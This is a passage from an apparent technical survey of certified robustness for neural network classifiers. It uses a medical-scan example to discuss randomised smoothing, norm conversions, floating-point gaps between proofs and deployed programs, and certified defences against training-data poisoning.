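Advocates of proofs reply that researchers have repeatedly overturned good test results with later attacks, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018 and Yu and colleagues in 2026. Some researchers even use the language of certification for attack tests. Yu and colleagues, for example, write that AutoAttack "certifies" the robustness of the defence they later broke.

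These failures mostly involved defences with an unusual component that interfered with the standard attacks. Results for plain adversarial training have been more stable. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested one such CIFAR-10 model with a newer attack and measured 65.95% accuracy, compared with 65.87% under AutoAttack. Close agreement between different attacks makes a large hidden weakness less likely but cannot rule one out, since the attacks may miss the same adversarial inputs.

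An attack test is most informative for the doctor with a surprising diagnosis when it succeeds. If a search finds a scan that the model classifies as healthy within 0.5 of the observed one, no valid certificate of radius 0.5 can exist, and the doctor knows that a perturbation of that size could have produced the finding. A failed search is some evidence of stability, and a better search gives stronger evidence.

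### When sampling is enough

The case for testing is stronger when the only concern is random noise. The relevant property is then probabilistic robustness, which *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) defines using the probability that a random perturbation from a specified distribution changes the output. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training against the worst case is too conservative, and that requiring stability under most perturbations reduces accuracy less.

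This chance is easy to estimate. If a hospital adds typical scanner noise to a scan 3,000 times and the diagnosis never changes, it can be 95% confident that such noise would change the diagnosis less than 0.1% of the time. The calculation doesn't need gradients or access to the model's weights, and it works for a model of any size. As *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out, the result is a probability about a probability, because no finite sample can show for certain that the rate is below a given limit.

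The noise in the test also has to match the noise in use, because a test with the wrong kind of noise could give a precise but misleading result. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a cautious estimate for cases where nobody knows the noise distribution. The paper also distinguishes noise that is the same for every input from noise that depends on the input, as when a scanner is noisier in the bright parts of an image.

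The doctor's scan already contains noise, and adding more shows how stable the diagnosis is around the observed scan. The doctor can treat the noisy copies as a fair sample of possible clean scans only by assuming that the noise is symmetric and that all nearby clean scans were about equally likely beforehand. The second assumption is doubtful for a rare disease, because healthy scans are much more common.

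## Whether the certified region contains the noise and attacks that occur

A certificate guarantees a stable output only for disturbances smaller than its radius, so its usefulness depends on how large real disturbances are in the same norm. On large images, even faint noise can have a larger norm than the radii that researchers can certify.

### Converting a radius between norms

If each of d input numbers changes by e, the L2 length of the change is e√d. A certificate with an L2 radius of r therefore covers every perturbation with an L-infinity size of up to r/√d. For any larger L-infinity limit, some perturbations are not covered, because changing every number by the full limit gives an L2 length greater than r. The table applies this to three standard image sets, where 1/255 is one grey level.

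| Images | Input numbers | √d | L-infinity limit covered by an L2 radius of 1 | L2 length if every number changes by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 9.1/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 4.6/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 0.66/255 | 12.2 |

On an ImageNet picture, an L2 radius of 1 does not even allow every number to change by one grey level.

In the other direction, an L-infinity radius of e covers every L2 perturbation only up to length e, since a longer one can put its whole length into one input value. Neither norm is stricter in general.

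### Sensor noise

Suppose a camera or scanner adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one grey level to each number in an ImageNet-sized picture. Few people would notice the noise. Its typical L2 length is 388/255, or about 1.52, and because the picture contains so many numbers, practically every draw is between 1.51 and 1.53 long. Practically none falls within a certified radius of 1, or within the radius of 1.145 for the doctor's scan.

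An L-infinity certificate would suit this noise better. The largest change to any of the 150,528 numbers is usually four or five grey levels, so a radius of 8/255 would cover nearly every draw.

The L2 certificate fails here because it must cover perturbations in every direction, including the worst. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 1.52 in the worst direction could overturn any majority below about 99.9%. We have no reason to expect sensor noise to point in that direction, and for a smoothed model we can calculate how much difference this makes.

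The smoothed model adds its own noise to the observed scan, which already contains sensor noise. Two independent Gaussian noises add up to one slightly wider Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of

√(0.5² + (1/255)²) ≈ 0.500015.

The observed scan's vote share, averaged over all possible sensor noise, equals the share the clean scan would receive with smoothing noise of 0.500015 instead of 0.5.

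These two clouds of noisy copies are almost impossible to tell apart. Copies in the original cloud lie about 194 from the clean scan, give or take 0.35. The sensor noise is nearly at right angles to the smoothing noise, so it adds only about 0.006 to that distance. The clouds' total variation distance, the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of outcomes, is about 0.007, so no class's average vote share can change by more than that, whatever the base model. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) uses the same limit to certify smoothed models against shifts of the input.

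A stable average could still hide large differences between one draw of sensor noise and another. But the smoothing theorem also limits how fast vote shares can change, which at σ = 0.5 is by at most 0.8 per unit of distance. A standard result about Gaussian noise says that a function with Lipschitz constant L, given noise of standard deviation s, differs from its average by more than t with probability at most

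2 × exp( −t² / (2L²s²) ),

however many dimensions there are. With L = 0.8, s = 1/255 and t = 0.02, this is about three in a billion.

Together, the two steps show that one-grey-level noise almost never moves a vote share by more than 0.03. A clean scan whose leading class has 53% of the votes will therefore almost always keep its answer, whereas the worst-case formula required about 99.9%. If the true vote share for the rare disease at the observed scan is 99%, sensor noise is an extremely unlikely explanation, because for any clean scan with a share below 96%, the chance that noise would raise it to 99% is at most three in a billion. The argument applies only to the smoothed model, since a base model's answer can change abruptly.

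It also depends on the noise being independent across numbers. If a change in exposure makes every number one grey level brighter, the perturbation has the same length of 1.52, but it always points in the same direction, so its effects don't average out. The smoothing theorem then allows a vote share of 99% to fall to 24%.

Stronger noise weakens the guarantee too. The average vote share could change by up to 0.17 if the noise has a standard deviation of five grey levels, and by up to 0.60 if it has a standard deviation of ten. These limits are for the worst possible base model, and a real one may be much more stable. A hospital would have to measure its scanner's noise, including any pattern shared between pixels, before relying on this calculation.

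### The dispute over small-norm attackers

Attackers can choose the direction of a perturbation, so this averaging argument does not apply to them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a set of rules for attackers for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of a system and an attacker that fit those rules. It calls a rough analysis of this kind "the bare minimum".

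A region defined by a small-norm limit often excludes real attacks, because attackers need not keep their changes small. Mangal and colleagues note a second criticism, that these limits assume an attacker who has complete control over every input number. Someone who can edit every number in a medical scan file can probably also replace the file with another patient's scan, which no small radius covers.

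A more realistic attacker has to deceive both the model and a radiologist who looks at the same scan, and so has a reason to keep changes faint. But faint changes can still have a large L2 norm, as the sensor noise does, so the certificate covers only some of the attacks that the radiologist would miss.

Besides treating small-norm robustness as a minimum requirement, Mangal and colleagues argue that it is a sign of a sound model, because a model whose answer flips under tiny changes is probably using features that people would consider irrelevant. They also point to research on vehicles and other machines that steer by camera, which suggests that more robust vision can make the whole system provably safer. These are good reasons to train robust models, but they don't help the doctor show that a particular disturbance was small.

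### Rotations and shifts

Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates for the usual norms are also unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Suppose neighbouring pixel values in an ImageNet-sized picture typically differ by five grey levels. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel then produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 7.6, although the content is the same.

Smoothing can be adapted to changes such as rotation by randomising the change. To certify against rotation, a program rotates the picture by many random angles, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the model assigns 84% of the copies to one class, the half-space argument gives a certified radius of about 10 degrees. The formula does not include the number of pixels, because the attacker here can change only the angle.

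This method of certifying rotation assumes that two rotations in a row have the same effect as one rotation by the sum of their angles. That is only approximately true of digital pictures, because each rotation estimates new pixel values from old ones and may cut off the corners. A valid certificate has to allow for that error. It also covers only rotation, so a picture that is both rotated and recompressed needs a certificate for the combination.

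### When the region contains too much

A certified region can include changes that should alter the model's answer. Suppose an early sign of disease makes a patch of 10 by 10 pixels ten grey levels brighter in all three colours. This changes 300 numbers and has an L2 length of about 0.68, less than half that of the one-grey-level sensor noise, because the noise affects the whole picture.

If a model labels a scan "healthy" with a certified radius of 1.145, it would give the same answer with this patch added. The certificate would then prove that the model misses the disease shown by the patch. If the model labels a scan containing the patch "rare disease" with the same radius, it would give that answer without the patch too, so the diagnosis cannot depend on the patch alone.

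Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits so that the correct label changed but the model's output did not. They call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models more vulnerable to invariance-based ones, so increasing the certified radius can replace one type of error with another.

The problem may come partly from the training data. Standard datasets contain features that predict the label and are hard to change with a small perturbation, but that do not fully determine what the label should be. If every training scan of a rare disease came from a machine that adds a wide black border, a model could learn to recognise the border instead of the disease. Its answers would be accurate on similar test scans and easy to certify. Training for a large radius favours such features over faint signs of disease.

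For the doctor, the ideal region would contain the scanner's noise and exclude medically important changes. No L2 radius can do both in this example, because the noise has an L2 length of 1.52 and the sign of disease only 0.68.

### Limits on smoothing in high dimensions

Three papers from 2020 proved that changing the kind of smoothing noise does little to enlarge L-infinity radii if the certificate uses only vote shares.

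Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the simplest argument, using a base model that adds up its d input numbers and answers A if the total is below some threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each number mostly cancels, changing the total by about σ√d. An attacker who raises every number by e changes the total by e × d, so the attack matches the noise once e reaches about σ/√d. Changing the shape of the noise hardly helps, because the sum of many independent random numbers is nearly Gaussian whatever distribution they come from.

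Suppose the top class has 99% of the votes on an ImageNet-sized picture, the runner-up has 1%, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5. Gaussian noise certifies an L-infinity radius of about 0.76 grey levels. Kumar and colleagues' bound shows that no other symmetric, continuous noise with the same standard deviation, added independently to each number in the picture, could certify more than about 2.3 grey levels. Uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, could certify at most 0.003 grey levels.

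Blum and colleagues study how strong the noise must be when the noise on different pixel values can be related. A certificate that works for every base model needs noise whose distribution stays nearly the same after any shift the attacker can make. For an image with d pixel values and an L-infinity limit of e, the attacker can choose from at least d/2 shifts at right angles to one another, each with an L2 length of roughly e√d. To mask all of these shifts, the noise must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to √d for nearly every pixel.

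Suppose we want to certify a limit of 8/255 on an ImageNet-sized picture whenever the top class leads by more than half of the votes. By the theorem, the typical noise level must then be at least 0.61 per number, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Gaussian noise would need a level of about 18, so another kind of noise might do better at any given image size. But both figures grow with √d, where d is the count of numbers in the image, and even noise of 0.61 would obscure most of a picture.

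Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying an L2 radius and dividing it by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do. They used this method to certify correct answers for 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, the best result among the methods they compared, but still considered that rate too low for uses where security matters.

Their other experiment is more encouraging. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels across and increased σ in proportion to √d. Certified accuracy at each L-infinity radius stayed about the same. An enlarged picture contains no new detail, so it can tolerate more noise. A high-resolution scan in which a few fine details matter would probably tolerate much less noise.

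The broadest result comes from Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They require two things of a useful smoothing method:

- If a class has slightly more than half of the votes at an input, it keeps at least half everywhere within the certified radius.
- For any two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart, some base model receives noticeably different vote shares.

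The second condition excludes noise so strong that all pictures look alike. Yang and colleagues prove that any method meeting both conditions has an L-infinity radius of at most a constant divided by √d. The L2 radius is at most a constant, so it cannot grow with the size of the picture. This holds even if the noise distribution changes from one input to the next.

Yang and colleagues also showed that uniform noise works well for the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A dead pixel is a real fault that an L1 certificate can cover in full. It changes three numbers in a colour picture by at most 1 each, so its L1 size is at most 3. At that radius, their method certified correct answers for 43% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 19% for the best earlier method.

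There are several ways around the limits in these theorems. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the base model than its vote shares, although one algorithm that did so was 100 times slower. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions first. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does this by smoothing in a space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary, which attackers can exploit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths twice in lower-dimensional spaces and derives an L2 radius for the full picture. The theorems do not apply to proofs that follow L-infinity bounds through a network's layers.

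### Scalp photographs

A recent medical study illustrates how small a certified region can be. In *Quantum-inspired orthogonal adapters for certifiably robust medical image classification* (2026), the company EigenOrbit and dermatologists in Trieste adapted a certified ImageNet network to diagnose hair loss from close-up photographs of the scalp. The diagnosis data came from 143 patients, according to an announcement in Business News This Week.

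Such datasets are too small to train a certified network from scratch, and ordinary fine-tuning raises the network's Lipschitz bound, which shrinks its certificates. The team instead added layers that can rotate a vector but not change its length. Each new layer multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 1, so the original bound still holds. The table compares this method with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added weights.

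| Method | Correct | Correct and certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-preserving layers | 80.4% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 35.6% | 0% |
| LoRA | 71.5% | 31.6% | 0% |

The new method nearly doubles the share of certified diagnoses but is about two points less accurate than full fine-tuning. Attack tests found no successful perturbation within a certified radius, as expected if the certificates are sound. The team still plans to validate the method patient by patient on larger datasets, so it is too early to say how well these figures apply to new patients.

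The announcement cites changes such as a slight rotation, recompression, or a second photograph of the same area as motivation for the work. An L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, almost certainly covers none of them. If the network takes images of the usual ImageNet size, this radius allows a change of one grey level in 1,296 pixel values, less than 1% of the total, or a change of 0.09 of a grey level in every value.

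Storing a picture in whole grey levels rounds each number by up to half a level. The resulting change has a typical L2 length of about 0.44, or 112/255, which is slightly more than the larger certified radius of 108/255. A recompression that typically changed each number by one grey level would have a length of 1.52, more than ten times the smaller radius. A second photograph would also differ in framing, light and the position of individual hairs.

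The averaging argument for sensor noise does not extend to this network, because its certificates come from a Lipschitz bound and not from votes over noisy copies. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the margin varies between draws of noise. But the average margin can still fall by as much as the bound allows for the full length of the noise, for instance if the margin shrinks steadily in every direction from the clean picture.

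The certificates do not show that a patient's diagnosis stays the same between two photographs, although it may well do so. Photographing each patient twice and counting how often the diagnosis changes would test this more directly.

### Gas spectra

Certificates are more promising for inputs made up of fewer numbers. In the dissertation *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection in Complex Environments*, Sy (2025) applied smoothing to a model that identifies twelve organic gases from terahertz spectra. Each spectrum is a list of 229 values showing how strongly a gas absorbs radiation at different frequencies.

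The gap between norms is much smaller for a spectrum of 229 values than for photographs, because √229 is about 15. Suppose a spectrum is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the smoothing noise is 0.1 and 99% of the noisy copies agree. The certified L2 radius is then about 0.23. This radius covers a shift of the whole spectrum by up to 1.5% of full scale, and most random noise with a standard deviation slightly below that. Good instruments may well stay within these limits.

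Pressure causes larger changes, because a gas's absorption lines widen as pressure rises. Sy trained the base model on spectra from one pressure, using 1,000 altered versions of each gas's spectrum. The alterations widened the lines, shifted the baseline and added noise. The base model misidentified 18 of 36 measured spectra. When Sy altered each measured spectrum many times in the same ways and took a majority vote of the model's predictions, the errors fell to one. An earlier model trained on all pressures made three errors.

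This is a large improvement, although 36 spectra are too few to rule out a true error rate of about 12%. The improvement is in accuracy, so the certificate needs a separate argument. Sy quotes the smoothing theorem for Gaussian noise, but the votes also use copies with widened lines and shifted baselines. The theorem assumes that changing the input shifts the distribution of copies without changing its shape. Widening violates this assumption because its effect depends on the spectrum.

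The theorem would still apply if each copy first received Gaussian noise of a fixed strength, because the later alterations could then count as part of a randomised base model. The certificate would cover small additive changes to the spectrum, but not a change of pressure as such.

The printed formula for the radius also differs from the theorem, multiplying the difference between the two Φ⁻¹ terms by σ² instead of σ/2. The two agree only at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.1 the printed formula gives a radius five times too small, which is safe, but at σ = 1 it gives twice the radius that the theorem supports.

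A certificate for pressure might be possible if the vote used random amounts of widening, as the rotation certificate uses random angles. When collisions between molecules widen a line twice, the two widths add, as angles do. But a program can widen the lines of an observed spectrum and cannot reliably narrow them, so the certificate would need noise that is never negative and a proof that covers such noise.

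## Whether the proof covers the program that runs

Most robustness proofs are about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every step, so the program that runs computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. A certificate that is correct for the exact network can therefore fail for the program.

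### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Neural networks mostly use the 32-bit version, which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The 64-bit version keeps 53 binary digits.

In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the order of operations can change a sum. The next number after 2^53 that the computer can store is 2^53 + 2, so if a program adds 1 to 2^53, the result rounds back to 2^53, and subtracting 2^53 then leaves 0. If the program subtracts 2^53 first and then adds 1, it gets the correct answer, 1.

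Each unit in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, often in no fixed order. Graphics processors split a long sum into parts and add them in parallel, and the grouping can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. *TAO* (2025) also lists merged operations and changes in scheduling as reasons the same network can give slightly different results.

Rounding can even make an increasing function decrease in places. SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, is x / (|x| + 1), and in exact arithmetic it never falls as x rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that its 32-bit version gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.9374999 at a slightly larger x.

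### Errors inside verified regions

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that such small differences can invalidate certificates. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and certified images with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, at L-infinity radii of 0.1 and 2/255 respectively. They took 32 certified images from each dataset, darkened each one until the verifier could only just certify it, and searched the certified region for an image that the running network labelled differently.

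They repeated the search for five standard ways of computing the network's layers on CPUs and GPUs, for a total of 320 cases. The search succeeded in 82 of them, 66 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on MNIST. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

All of these failures lay almost exactly on the decision boundary. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds left some margin. Jia and Rinard still warn against relying on this margin, or on verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, because neither provides a bound on the rounding error.

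Rounding in the certifier's own arithmetic can also make the computed radius slightly too large. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for such cases by searching just inside the edge of the certified region around unaltered test images. For linear classifiers that separate two handwritten digits, they succeeded on up to 23% of images when they measured the perturbation's length with ordinary rounded arithmetic, but on at most 0.16% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on that length.

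Jin and colleagues also found a successful perturbation for each of 9,671 images on an ordinarily trained network, then ran a verifier on each image at exactly the distance of its perturbation. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of them. A certified radius is often too large by only a tiny amount, in one example only in the 13th decimal place. But they also constructed a linear classifier with an error of about 1,000, so subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius is not safe in general.

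### Theoretical and practical soundness

The usual fix for errors in the certifier's arithmetic is outward rounding, in which the certifier calculates with intervals and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. In Jin and colleagues' tests on random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

Outward rounding keeps the proof valid for the exact network, but not necessarily for the deployed one. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the output of the exact network, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed program can produce, whatever order of addition it uses. They prove three results about intervals, using plain sums as the test case.

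- The interval always contains the exact sum. It also contains the program's result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the program.
- If the program can use any order, the interval may miss its result. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2^53 never has to round, so its interval is the single number 2^53 + 2. A program that starts with 2^53 loses each 1 in turn and ends with 2^53.
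- Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably give the lowest possible result, so a verifier cannot use that order as a safe worst case.

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the true worst order is NP-hard. Methods such as CROWN have the same weakness, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic.

A network's designer can make it behave normally in one computing environment and wrongly in another. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on such networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All eight missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of four tests. In one of those two, changing the environment cut the network's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. In the other, the wrong behaviour did not appear in any of the eight settings they tried, although the rules of the arithmetic allow it.

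### Rounded noise in smoothing

Randomised smoothing is less affected by rounding inside the network. Its theorem holds for any base model, including one whose answers vary at random. It therefore still holds when the order of addition changes, as long as each answer depends only on the current noisy copy and the hospital always runs the model in the same way.

The theorem relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlapping, but rounding in the program can remove almost all of that overlap. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that when a program adds noise to a pixel value and rounds, the last digits of the result can depend on the original value. For a typical CIFAR-10 picture, they find another picture that differs by at most 2/255 in any value, yet the chance that a noisy copy of the first could also have come from the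 second is at most about two in ten million. A base model that responded to those last digits could therefore classify the noisy copies of the two pictures quite differently.

Voráček and Hein constructed a model for which standard smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around one input, although another input 0.82 away received a different answer. They also described a classifier with certificates of radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warned that a dishonest company could use this to mislead a regulator who certifies models on a known test set.

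Their repair draws each noisy pixel value directly from a grid of whole brightness levels instead of adding noise to a stored number. It does this using random integers and probabilities calculated in advance to high precision. With one set of noise reused for all images, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 for the standard method.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the certified accuracies from the two methods never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, so published smoothing results are probably close to correct for models that were not built to exploit the flaw. The repair has so little downside for images that there is no good reason to leave it out.

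### A safety allowance on the margin

Voráček and Hein expected rounding errors to be very small in networks with low Lipschitz constants. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this using the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. On three honestly trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates with radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 around points very close to the decision boundary. At the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no false certificates.

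When Murray gave the networks hostile weights, however, the search refuted 0.25% of the certificates on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The true shares of false certificates may be higher, since the search can miss failures.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no constant limits the change per unit of distance. Murray keeps the exact network's constant L and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. An answer with margin m is certified at radius r if

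m − L × r − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The proof moves from the computed margin at the observed input to the exact margin there, then to the exact margin at another input within r, and finally to the computed margin at that input. The first step needs E₁, which bounds the rounding error in the margin at the observed input, and the last needs E₂, which bounds it at every other input within r.

In the two-input network used earlier, the margin at (1, 0.5) is 1 and L is 2, so the exact certified radius is 0.5. With 32-bit arithmetic, the two allowances total less than a millionth, so the certified radius falls only to about 0.4999995.

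For larger networks, Murray calculates the allowances layer by layer from the weights and the size of the numbers passing through. Unlike ordinary intervals, the bound on each sum holds whatever order the program adds the products in. So far, the method covers only fully connected networks with ReLUs or similarly simple steps. The table shows the share of all test inputs that received certificates, whether or not the network classified them correctly. EMNIST is a larger set of handwritten characters. The last column uses extra measurements from a 64-bit run to tighten the allowances.

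| Data | L2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | With allowance | With tightened allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST (62 classes) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same design, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm about 207 times its radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The loss probably comes more from conservative bounds than from real failures, since Murray's search found none at that radius.

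The allowance rejected every false certificate Murray had found and certified nothing on the hostile networks. A computer has checked the proofs, but nobody has formally verified the program that calculates the certificates, so a small gap between proof and program remains.

### Repairing the program and the rules

A hospital can also change the program to match the proof. If the program always adds numbers in one known order, and the verifier uses the same order and precision, outward rounding becomes practically sound. But fixing the order slows networks down and takes engineering work.

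Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because the order of addition does not affect a sum of whole numbers unless it exceeds the largest number the computer can store. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value removes the accumulated error. The network then has to work well with these coarser numbers.

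Verifying the program's code directly would answer this question most completely, but current tools are far from ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks involving neural-network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of tasks and the wrong one on 3%.

Developers of neural-network verifiers have started to address the problem. Several of them co-wrote *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), which Szász and colleagues credit with the term "implementation gap". The developers' annual competition has also had to deal with counterexamples that work on one machine and fail on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore gives two sets of results, one of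 which allows a small numerical tolerance.

The 2026 rules are stricter. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that, with a tolerance, one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted region and work in a fixed reference environment. If the counterexample's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

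Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the implementation. The rules make scoring fairer but do not make the certificates sound in practice. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, among the tools that assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations.

### Honest and hostile networks

Rounding is a minor concern for a 32-bit network that wasn't built to fool the verifier, provided the output has a large margin. The known failures on such networks occur at the very edge of a certified region, and the perturbations that worry the doctor are thousands of times larger than the rounding errors. The hospital should still check how much of the margin is left after subtracting the certified bound on the output's change. If almost nothing is left, it should repeat the calculation with an allowance for rounding.

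Certified bounds call for more caution when a model runs in low-precision arithmetic. Rounding errors in a 16-bit format with 11 binary digits of precision are about 8,000 times as large as in the 32-bit format, and Murray's method certified nothing in the 16-bit format.

If the network comes from someone the hospital does not trust, a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic offers little protection. High accuracy and a wide margin do not help, because the hostile networks had both. The hospital should require a certificate that covers the arithmetic its computers will use, or train its own network.

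### Poisoned training data

Even if the hospital trains its own network, it is vulnerable to data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data. Every certificate takes the network's weights as given. If an attacker adds scans that teach the model to associate a black border with a rare disease, the model may diagnose that disease from a healthy patient's unaltered scan that has such a border, with a large, valid certified radius.

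Poisoning the training data can also weaken certificates. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) first tried an attack designed for ordinary training. It cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the targeted class from 92.71% to 0.36%, but a network trained on noisy images fell only from 88.84% to 88.38%.

They then designed an attack on the certificates that made changes too small to see in training images of one class and left the labels correct. The average certified radius for that class fell by more than 30% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The poisoned images also worked against other smoothing-based training methods and other network designs. The certificates were still valid, but the attack could leave a hospital unable to certify one diagnosis.

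Certificates against poisoning treat the training set as part of the input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes applying smoothing to the whole process of training a model and making one prediction. The certificate guarantees that the prediction would have been the same even if an attacker had changed a limited amount of the training data.

One such method, bagging, trains many models on small random selections of the data and takes a majority vote. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) treats it as one of a wider family of methods. A model's vote can change only if its selection includes an altered example. If an attacker alters m of n examples and each model trains on k random draws, the chance that a model avoids all the altered ones is

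(1 − m/n)^k.

With 50,000 examples, 100 draws per model and 50 altered examples, each model has about a 90.5% chance of training on no altered examples, so the attacker can change at most 9.5% of the votes. A diagnosis that leads by 80% to 20% would still win by at least 70.5% to 29.5%, and it would still win with up to 178 altered examples. But a model trained on 100 scans is unlikely to be very accurate, and with 1,000 draws per model, the same lead is safe against only 17 altered examples.

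The method is least useful for a rare diagnosis. If only 50 of the 50,000 training scans show the disease, about 90% of the models were trained without any scans of it and are very unlikely to vote for it. No other method could certify such a diagnosis against changes to 50 training examples either, because an attacker could relabel all 50 scans and leave no examples labeled with the disease.

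## How large a model, and how large a radius, can be certified

Researchers can now certify image classifiers with two billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), but only for radii so small that no one would notice the change. Exact proofs are practical only for much smaller networks. Certificates for language models mostly cover tasks where the model chooses between a few fixed answers, and they often allow for only a few changed words.

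### Why exact proofs are slow

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete because these networks can represent logic puzzles. Suppose a puzzle has n yes-or-no choices and m conditions, each of the form "a or b or not c". We give the network one input for each choice, which can take any value from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). A single ReLU then tests a condition:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

The result is 0 if a and b are "no" and c is "yes", and 1 for every other combination of definite answers. For each input x, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. It then adds up the m condition results and subtracts these terms, so the total reaches m only at an input that solves the puzzle.

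A verifier that could always determine whether the total reaches m could therefore solve every such puzzle. Checking a proposed solution takes one run of the network, but every known method for finding a solution takes time that grows exponentially with n on the hardest puzzles. Networks trained on real data are often easier to verify, so branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, can still finish on many of them.

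Relaxations avoid this search but give looser bounds. In the two-input network from the earlier proof example, linear relaxation at e = 0.45 gave a lower bound of −0.10 on a margin whose true minimum was 0.10. The upper line on the unstable ReLU was already as low as possible, so a different upper line would not have helped. Such methods relax each unit separately, and the errors build up in a deep network.

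Enclosing several units together gives tighter bounds than enclosing each one separately, but takes more computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026) propose a compromise between the two approaches in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*.

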